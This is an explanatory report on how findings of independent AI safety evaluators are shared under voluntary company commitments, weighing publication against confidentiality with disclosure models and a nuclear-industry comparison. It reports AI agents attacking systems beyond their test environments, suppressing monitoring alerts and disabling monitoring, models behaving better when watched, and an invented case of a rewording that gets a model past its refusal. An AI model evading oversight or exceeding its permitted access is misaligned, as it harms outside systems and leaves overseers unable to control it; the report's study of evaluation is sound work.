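# Publishing the Findings of Independent AI Safety Evaluators under Voluntary Commitments

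## What companies have promised and who sees the results

In AI safety, an independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a company's AI models, safeguards or safety practices. Most of the work concerns frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) whose models are among the most capable. These companies also run their own tests, and they usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge that a developer's staff may lack, and they have less to lose from a bad result. They are also scarce. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put their number at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which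 tests what models can do in biology. Academics, government agencies and consulting firms do similar work.

Apart from some duties in state and EU law, AI developers give outside evaluators access voluntarily. Since 2023, the large companies have made several public promises to do so. The promises are fairly clear that outsiders will conduct evaluations but much vaguer about who will see the results. A finding consists of an evaluator's conclusion, the evidence for it and its stated limits, and these parts are easily separated before they reach a reader.

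### What evaluators do

The most familiar kind of evaluation is the capability test. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory biology or breaking into a simulated computer network, and counts how many it completes. A high score suggests that the model might help someone do harm. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model might have done better with more time or a better-designed test. Anyone reading SecureBio's results on OpenAI's Astra model, for example, needs to know how long the testing lasted. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before release, that SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, and that it then received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such work, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

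Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters and monitoring around them. To test these safeguards, an evaluator acts as an attacker and tries to get past them. If the attempt succeeds, the evidence includes a working method of attack as well as a score, which makes this the most awkward kind of finding to publish.

Other evaluators run few tests or none. When reviewing a company's own methods, an evaluator reads the company's test results and the argument based on them, then assesses whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The evaluator cannot check some facts, such as whether the documents describe the same model that customers will use. For these, it relies on an attestation, a formal statement by the company that the fact is true.

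Lastly, an evaluator can check whether a company follows its own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out safeguards that the company must add as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Checking compliance with such a policy resembles a financial audit. The evaluator needs to examine records, interview staff and see what they do when a deadline is close. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its systems and people, have a clearer advantage here than in other kinds of evaluation.

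All four kinds of work produce results with narrow limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. Evaluators also worry that models behave better when they notice they are being tested. Mallen still thought the evidence was worth having, and said there was now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue some very long-term goal. Statements like this are useful to the public only when their qualifications are included.

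### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to have their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangers, and to publish a report with each significant new public release. Each report was to cover the model's limitations, the results of adversarial testing, and the safety evaluations the company had conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as the company could responsibly disclose them.

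This is the closest any of these commitments comes to a promise to publish results, but the company writes the report and decides what it can responsibly disclose. Outside testers gained no right to publish anything, or even to correct the company's description of their work. The system card is roughly what this promise looks like in practice.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, each company undertook to write a safety framework that sets thresholds of intolerable risk, and to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out these undertakings. A company may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society,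 but it should still share the fuller detail with trusted parties, including its home government. The companies also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risk.

Commercial sensitivity alone does not justify using the exception. The company has to weigh it against the public benefit, but the commitments appoint nobody else to do the weighing. The transparency commitment covers how a company runs its safety process, so a company could describe its use of outside evaluators at length and release none of their findings. The Seoul text does contain an early form of tiered disclosure, the practice of giving different readers different amounts of detail. In a statement on the later Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the companies' commitments to follow safety plans but said that governments needed to enforce the transparency of those plans.

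### The pledges of September 2026

The next promises followed a summer in which AI agents attacked systems outside their test environments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He offered one step that Anthropic would take without waiting for anyone else. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the company would give independent evaluators employee-level access so they could report incidents, assess whether staff follow safety practices, and examine a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same.

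This is a promise of much more access than companies made in 2023 and 2024, but it includes little about publication. In Outlook India's account, the evaluators can report incidents, but it is unclear who receives the reports, and there is no commitment to make them public. The difference between reporting and publishing matters most for embedded evaluators, because they will see more of what a company would normally keep secret. Within days, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. NPR pointed out that Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to companies, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. If the findings were public, readers might be able to judge whether that relationship had softened them. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier,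 Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned to principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as morally binding. It sets out four layers of controls and audits, most of which The Tribune reproduced word for word in *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

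The bottom layer is internal controls. Each company must monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that staff repair what is broken. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The top layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors, which oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and external evaluators, and ensures that someone fixes the problems.

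Under the Accord, the outside evaluator's report goes to the company's board and need go no further. The Tribune and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) between them quote or summarise the preamble, all four layers, the agreement to hold regular meetings on standards, and a closing passage on possible future laws. None of these passages requires anyone to publish an evaluator's findings, in full or in summary, or gives the evaluator a right to publish them. They don't forbid publication either, so a company could choose to release its auditor's report. The signatories declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but a report that the public may never read seems unlikely to do that.

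The evaluator's question is also narrow, because it covers only whether controls operate as the company intended. An auditor could truthfully answer yes about controls that were too weak to begin with, and the four layers include no request for the auditor to judge whether the controls are strong enough. The layers are closest to the fourth kind of work described above, checking whether a company follows its own rules, and they include capability testing only as something the company does itself. The public might therefore not learn what a model can do even if an Accord audit were published in full.

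Commentators have disagreed about how much the gaps matter. Business Standard noted that the Accord sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counted the freedom to choose an auditor as a strength, since it avoids government licensing, and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke its public promises. The exact wording of those promises would then matter a great deal, because a company that never promised to publish could hire an auditor and show the report only to its board without breaking its word. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with work of very different quality. Avani Desai's firm sells such assessments and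 would gain from stricter rules, but that interest does not invalidate her objection.

Administration officials later met the signatories on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. By 31 December they are to make public how they will put their internal controls in place, but this requirement does not cover the auditors' conclusions about those controls. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) added that the companies would coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they had stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safeguards. Such standards could well include a rule on publication.

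### From raw evidence to the system card

A finding can go through five or six versions between an evaluator's notes and the sentence that a member of the public reads, losing detail along the way. In an invented example, an evaluator sets a model to attack 40 simulated company networks, once with its safeguards off and once with them on. With the safeguards off, the model completes 18 of the attacks and fails at 22, though in nine of those 22 it is still making progress when it reaches the time limit. With the safeguards on, it completes five of the same 18, each time after a simple rewording of the request gets it past the refusal.

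The raw evidence is the record of those 80 runs. It leaves out anything the evaluator had no time to try, and at this stage the evaluator may be the only one who knows about those gaps. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

The evaluator uses the record to write a full private report for the company, its board or a government. In it, the evaluator gives all the numbers and concludes that the safeguards reduce the danger but don't remove it, and that 18 is probably an underestimate because the figure might have reached 27 with more time. The report usually leaves out the runs themselves, so readers can no longer check what the evaluator counted as a completed attack. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back the next year may also choose milder wording without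 falsifying anything. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

The board committee then reads the report or a briefing on it. Directors have little time, and most have no training in computer security. The company's managers may be in the room to explain the result. "Five out of 40" sounds reassuring, but the rewording trick, which takes little skill to repeat, may not appear until page 30. A government may have better experts, but the Accord's layers do not include one among the recipients.

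If the evaluator or the company then decides to publish, the next step is redaction, which means removing information from the report before publication. Few people would object to removing the wording that defeated the safeguards. But someone might also remove the nine unfinished runs, on the ground that the time limits expose commercially sensitive details of how the model operates. Readers would then lose the only reason to think that 18 is too low. A one-line redaction statement, in which the evaluator states publicly whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions, would repair much of this damage. Whether the evaluator can make that statement depends on the contract. Some contracts give the company an approval right, which lets it block publication until it has agreed to the text. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four evaluators are directly relevant to this issue.

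A public summary is even shorter. An example might be "Without safeguards, the model completed just under half of the attacks, and the safeguards stopped most of those." This is accurate and fair as far as it goes, but readers take the first figure as an estimate, when the evaluator meant it as a minimum.

Finally, the company describes the result in its system card, perhaps by saying that the model failed at 87.5% of attacks in external testing with safeguards active. That figure is correct (35 of 40) but misleading, because it credits the safeguards with the 22 attacks at which the model failed even without them. Of the 18 attacks the model could complete without safeguards, the safeguards stopped 13, or 72%. The card also omits the evaluator's conclusion and instead gives a number that reads like an endorsement. Desai made the related point that customers may take limited findings for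 approval of the whole system if major risks fall outside what the evaluator examined.

A company may fairly object that an evaluator's figure is out of date. Evaluation often runs in a cycle of testing, repair and more testing before release, so the developer may have closed the gap the evaluator found by the time the system card appears, and the old figure would then misrepresent the released product. A reader who had both the evaluator's account and the company's could check whether this had happened. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, according to NPR, but system cards often give little detail behind their results, and where the system card is the only public account, readers have nothing to compare it with. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now".

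People who agree that outsiders should examine frontier models disagree about how much of the findings the public should see. Some want evaluators to publish their findings in full unless there is a specific reason to hold something back. Others would share the findings only with the company, its board and, where necessary, a government, because they think these are the people who can fix the faults and that outsiders might exploit them. A compromise is to publish a summary and give a fuller private report only to readers who need the detail and can protect it.

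## The case for publishing by default

Within days of Amodei's call for embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum. The signatories included the Nobel laureate in physics Geoffrey Hinton, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the heads of several evaluation organisations, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project. They want companies to allow the "public release of findings and evidence". Under the letter's terms, a company may ask for redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety, and the redaction process must have a time limit.

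Under these terms, a company that wants a passage removed has to justify the removal, and embarrassment is not an accepted reason. The evaluator does not have to show that the public needs the finding. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion column in India's Financial Express, makes the same distinction between protecting technical details and protecting a company's image. The signatories also want evaluators to publish their methods, the access they had and the terms they worked under, and to be free to describe disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. Many of the signatories are evaluators themselves and stand to gain from this, because public work builds their reputations.

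Even the companies have publicly endorsed part of the case for publishing by default, though not necessarily in their contracts. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Amodei said in September that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

### A promise that nobody can enforce

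When a law requires a safety measure, an inspector can demand the records and a court can impose a fine, but nobody has those powers over a voluntary promise. The remaining pressure comes from people who have something the company wants, such as customers, investors, possible recruits, and legislators deciding whether to regulate. These people can act on an evaluator's findings only if they have seen them.

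Suppose two companies each hire an auditor, and both auditors report that the company's monitoring misses a third of serious incidents. One company repairs its monitoring and the other ignores the report. Both have kept a promise to hire an auditor, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Each company's directors know how it responded, but they may share the managers' reasons for releasing the next model on time. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish broken promises, but someone would first have to notice that a company had broken one.

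At a 2024 workshop that Freedom to Tinker reported on, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outside evaluator gives people inside the company an independent assessment, but if the report stays private, everyone else still depends on the company's account of the results.

Publication may also help evaluators get better working conditions. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. The public knows how little time SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model only because SecureBio disclosed it. A company that expects such a disclosure has some reason to allow more time. All of this assumes that publicity changes what companies do, which can be checked against evidence from the AI industry and others.

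### Judging the evaluator as well as the company

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) made the fullest argument for publishing the evidence along with the conclusions. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She focused on the risk that humans lose control of AI. The science is so young, she argued, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies' public claims about this are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. An evaluator who spends a month inside a company and then announces that its practices are adequate has therefore made a string of difficult judgement calls that nobody else can assess.

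She proposes that evaluators publish as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but they could disagree with its interpretation. This would help show which evaluators were competent and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. It would also help settle doubts like those about Accenture's independence from Anthropic.

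Cotra also expects published evidence to help others working on the same problems. Researchers at AI companies told her that they read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle practical problems such as monitoring, but these documents seldom contain enough detail to copy. Competitors face legal and social barriers to sharing information privately, so they learn from each other mainly through publications. Scientists outside the companies would benefit too. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they stand to gain much less than company staff from moving fast, and she thinks they would balance speed and safety differently.

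Cotra admits that full transparency is out of reach. METR's report on how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code behind its analysis. She still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report is about as good as her own. This seems a little generous, because a reader without the prompts cannot repeat the analysis. But the reader can at least see what is missing and ask for it.

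Evaluators who favour publication disagree about what evaluators should do. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the result publicly. Cotra would rather have evaluators generate new evidence, since she thinks few of the existing claims are precise enough to check. Publication would help settle this disagreement, because people could compare the results of the two approaches.

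Publication also makes it harder for a company to rely on a flattering extract, such as the 87.5% in the invented system card, because anyone with the evaluator's report could see in a few minutes why the figure misleads.

### Why silence should count as bad news

An economist might reply that no rule about publication is necessary. Companies with good results will publish them, and the public can infer that the rest have bad results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the reasoning in 1981.

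Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law punishes false advertising. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to the purchase, because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever he leaves out, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

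Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows how this happens with a classroom example. Students have grade averages spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and each can disclose theirs to an employer or stay silent. If only those above 3.8 disclose, the silent students average 2.9, so the employer treats each of them as a 2.9. Anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now does better by disclosing. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.45, which gives the next group a reason to disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst students have nothing to gain by disclosing.

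If Milgrom's model held for AI, a company that kept an evaluator's report private would suffer almost as much as if the report were damning. Conrad Stosz's description of transparency as "quite poor" suggests that it does not hold very well. The condition most likely to fail is that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which makes any withholding visible. Milgrom suggested that someone might model a case where the buyer cannot check how much the seller knows, but he did not do so himself.

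He did examine the case where the buyer has time for only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman can then report the most favourable ones, and the buyer infers only that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. Most readers of a system card are in this position. If a company reports its three best safety scores out of 40, and the lowest of the three is 85%, even a thoroughly sceptical reader can conclude only that the other 37 are no higher than 85%. They might be 80% or 10%.

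### When nobody knows whether a finding exists

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information whose release would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. Dye's answer, as Smith presents it, is that a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it, so investors who hear nothing can't tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding bad news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops the model and finds that managers in this situation disclose only part of what they know.

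In the model applied to AI evaluations, a company's safety quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With probability p, the company has an evaluator's finding that reveals the number exactly. Otherwise it has nothing to publish. A company with a finding can publish or withhold it but cannot alter it. Readers know p, and the company wants their estimate of its quality to be as high as possible.

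Readers believe any finding they see. When they see none, they assume it would have been some value, x. A company whose finding is better than x will publish, since silence would make it look worse than it is, and one whose finding is worse than x will keep quiet.

The value of x depends on where silence comes from. With probability 1 − p there is no finding, and the average quality of such companies is ½. With probability px there is a finding but it lies below x, and these companies have an average quality of x/2. A reader's best estimate after silence is the weighted average:

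x = [(1 − p) × ½ + px × (x/2)] / [(1 − p) + px]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0

In the usual formula for its solution, the expression under the square root reduces to 1 − p, and the positive solution is:

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that the company holds a finding (p) | Threshold below which it keeps quiet (x) | Share of silent companies that are hiding a finding |
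|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

When readers think there is a 50% chance that a finding exists (p = 0.5), a company with a finding suppresses it if it is among the worst 41% of possible results (x = 0.41). Readers then rate a silent company at 0.41, even if its true quality is 0.05. Honest companies that never had an evaluation are also rated at 0.41, when readers would otherwise have put them at 0.5. At p = 0.99, readers rate the same poor company at only 0.09, and nine out of ten silent companies are suppressing a finding. When p reaches 1, x falls to 0 and companies suppress nothing, which is the result of Grossman and Milgrom.

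A company that wants readers to learn something from its silence could therefore announce every evaluation before it begins. The announcement would raise p to 1 for that evaluation and reveal almost nothing that an attacker or competitor could use. It has to come in advance because a company that waited for the result would announce only the evaluations that went well. One option is a public register of evaluations. Under the White House Accord, the public already knows that each signatory has agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026, so readers can draw some conclusion if no audit report appears in 2027. They know far less about tests before a model's release, because they can't tell whether a company commissioned two or ten.

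Even when an evaluation has been announced, a developer can hide a bad result if the evaluation might have been inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a model in which a seller's tests are occasionally inconclusive. When the seller learns that his product is poor, he says nothing, and buyers assume the test was inconclusive. Inconclusive results are probably common in AI because evaluators work to deadlines of a few days, so evaluators need to publish those results too.

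The argument depends on some assumptions that hold only roughly. Readers must be able to trust that a published finding is accurate. This is easier when the evaluator publishes it, or can at least correct the company's version, than when it appears only in a system card. Publication must also cause the company little loss. In another standard model that Smith sets out, a company loses a fixed amount whenever it discloses. On the scale used here, if publishing lost a company 0.1, say by revealing trade secrets, it would withhold any finding below 0.2 even though everyone knew the finding existed. Narrow redactions reduce this loss, which is a reason for supporters of publishing by default to accept them.

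The argument also depends on companies wanting to look safe. Most do, but a company might gladly publish a finding that its model is dangerously good at hacking, because the finding may impress investors as much as it worries regulators. Business managers also disclose bad news more often than these disclosure models predict. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. AI companies could have similar motives, in which case the thresholds in the table are too high.

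### How people read silence in practice

The assumption that readers draw the right conclusion from silence is the easiest to test in a laboratory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested it with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. The researchers also asked players what they expected others to do.

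The players knew that the sender always had a number, so the game lacked the uncertainty in Dye's model. In theory, senders with any number above 1 should have shown it, and a receiver who saw nothing should have guessed 1. In fact, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they could not see. The senders' expectations about the receivers were accurate on average, so they were right to think they would benefit from hiding low numbers.

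Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. People who read about AI safety rarely get any, because a company that keeps a bad report private will not usually reveal later what was in it, so its readers never learn that they were too trusting. A laboratory game for small sums is very different from a decision about a frontier model. Professional investors or officials may do better than the players did, but the public as a whole seems unlikely to.

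In the original model, a company had nothing to gain from hiding findings if everyone knew an evaluation had taken place (p = 1). Suppose instead that half of the readers ignore silence and go on assuming a quality of 0.5, while the other half reason correctly. A company that cares about the average opinion will then hide every finding below one third, because the readers who reason correctly put a silent company at one sixth, the others put it at one half, and the average is one third. Even if only a fifth of readers ignore silence, the company hides everything below one sixth.

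A VoxEU column about the experiments concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Journalists and analysts could do some of this for AI by reporting when an evaluator has finished its work but no findings have appeared. The public would still have to infer what the report contains, whereas they could read it if it were published. The experiments are therefore a reason to publish findings as well as to give advance notice of evaluations.

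### Companies that would rather not be evaluated

Under a voluntary system, a company can avoid publishing an evaluator's findings by declining to be evaluated, and the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to decline. If a private evaluation would have led one of them to fix a dangerous fault, requiring publication has made the public less safe.

Supporters of publication can answer that refusing an evaluation also withholds information, and does so more visibly than keeping a report private. Outsiders may not know whether a company has an unpublished bad report, but they can easily see that its competitors have named their evaluators and it has not. The reasoning about unravelling then applies to the decision to be evaluated, though less strongly, because a company might decline to protect its trade secrets or because it has no staff to spare, and readers cannot tell these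 motives from a fear of the result. Signatories of the Accord would also break a public promise by refusing.

A company is more likely to choose an evaluator, and accept an evaluation, if the evaluator will agree to keep quiet, which the Accord permits. Kokotajlo told NPR that the outcome then depends on "how much dignity" evaluators have about the terms they accept. An evaluator who insists on publishing may lose the work to one who doesn't. If the few dozen capable organisations all insisted on similar terms, a company would find it harder to replace them without people noticing. The open letter partly aims to coordinate evaluators in this way, and its signatories point to early use of the AEF-1 standard by evaluators including METR and SecureBio.

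None of this would influence a company that didn't care about its reputation for safety. A threat to publish also doesn't help when it prevents a useful private evaluation that would otherwise have gone ahead. It is hard to know how often that happens, since the companies that decline seldom explain why. Kokotajlo concludes that changing the balance of power will take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

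## The case for keeping findings confidential

The main argument for confidentiality is that a company will open more of its records, and its staff will speak more freely, if the findings stay confidential. Opponents of publishing by default argue that a promise to publish therefore changes what the evaluator finds, while supporters tend to take the findings as given and ask who should see them.

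Suppose an engineer knows that her team switched off a monitoring tool for a week to meet a deadline. If the evaluator's report were going to be public, she would probably answer questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. Leaving her name out would hardly protect her, because only four people could have told the evaluator. Her colleagues might blame her for the bad press, and she would lose money if she owned shares in the company. She would have more reason to mention the incident if she expected the report to go only to people who could repair the monitoring. Such candour matters most when an evaluator is checking whether a company follows its own rules, because the records may not show that anyone switched the tool off.

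Evaluators can keep conversations with a developer's staff confidential and still publish findings. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's November 2026 agreements give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to discussions with its researchers and engineers, as well as to code and training data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing information based on those discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can therefore use an engineer's remark to decide which records to examine, then publish a finding those records support. If the conversation is the only evidence and OpenAI declines to attest to the information, Apollo cannot publish it, but may say that OpenAI declined.

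Staff may also fear their employer more than they fear the public. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports that in a June 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that one of three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said his former colleagues were afraid to speak. A report that only managers read does not protect staff from those managers. But the signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that staff should raise concerns through an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, rather than publicly, once an adequate one existed.

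### Trade secrets and rivals

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that findings might reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators might take what they learned to a competitor. Some information is both commercially valuable and necessary for judging risk. For example, the fact that a company trained a model on a particular set of hacking exercises might explain why the model is dangerous and also show a rival how to build a similar one.

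Companies have acted on this fear before, even though it meant losing a supplier. Scale AI prepared training data for several frontier developers until June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company. TIME's *How Meta’s $14 Billion Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* reported that OpenAI and Google then began winding down their work with Scale. The possibility that Meta would learn how its rivals trained their models was apparently enough, without anyone having to show that Scale had leaked anything.

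Keeping reports confidential solves only part of this problem, because an evaluator who has spent three months inside a company remembers what she saw. The measures under discussion in October were meant to reduce that risk by having company employees watch embedded teams at work and by barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Capable evaluators are so scarce that the second measure could leave some companies without one.

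If a published evaluation reveals a trade secret, every rival can see it at once, the secret loses its legal protection, and nobody can reverse the damage. xAI made this point when it challenged a California law on the disclosure of training data, arguing that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This is a good reason to remove a technical detail from a report, but a much weaker reason to withhold the conclusion that a company's monitoring doesn't work, because that conclusion would be of little use to a competitor's engineers.

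### Evidence for a lawsuit

Anything a company publishes about its failures can also become evidence against it. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and created a public nuisance.

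Part of Bonta's evidence against OpenAI comes from the company itself. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta used both, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A cautious lawyer who read the complaint might advise another company not to publish such findings. Even warning the victims may add to the legal risk. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company's legal exposure was growing after it alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity.

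The fines could be small or large, depending on how a court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities that Bonta names, the fines would total $400,000. A court could also count every customer whom OpenAI misled, which would make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants court orders on how the company tests its models.

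Keeping findings private probably would not have protected OpenAI much, because investigators can subpoena private documents. The most striking claim in California's case against the company is that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI gave that number to the office of California Attorney General Bonta, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted that it was higher than anything the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

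He also argues that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading. A private report can make such a claim easier to prove by showing what the company knew when it reassured the public. OpenAI answered the suit by pointing to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

Companies would need a law to reliably keep evaluators' reports out of court, because a voluntary promise of confidentiality cannot do so. Most US states have such a law for hospitals. When doctors review a colleague's mistakes, a patient who sues generally cannot use the records of that review, but can still use the medical records. A similar law for AI might make companies more candid.

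### How nuclear plants review one another

Candour helps only if managers act on what they hear. Two OpenAI employees warned top executives about poor security months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the executives ignored them, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

In a hypothetical case, a confidential evaluation uncovers 20 serious faults, while a public one uncovers only 12 because staff are more guarded. If managers privately repair half of the faults they hear about, the confidential evaluation leads to ten repairs, and the public one does better only if publicity leads them to repair at least 11 of the 12. If they privately repair a quarter, the confidential evaluation leads to five repairs, and the public one needs only six to do better. The case for confidentiality is therefore strong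 where private pressure is strong, and the best evidence that private pressure can work comes from the US nuclear industry.

Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Its members, some of them experienced staff on loan from other operators, watch control-room crews and maintenance work, interview people at all levels, and compare what they see with INPO's standards of good practice, which go beyond the legal minimum. The team reports any weaknesses to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive. The company has to respond with a plan to fix them, and the next team checks whether it carried the plan out.

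INPO also gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (the best) to 5. The public never sees this rating, but the people whose opinion matters most to a chief executive do. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how INPO's president showed each company's ratings, by name, to a room full of the industry's chief executives. The ratings also go to the plants' insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly. It takes them into account when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant costs more to insure.

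The executives have good reasons to care about one another's plants. After Three Mile Island, they believed that a second serious accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them, hence Rees's title. They would also share the cost, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, requires every reactor's owner to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant where it happened.

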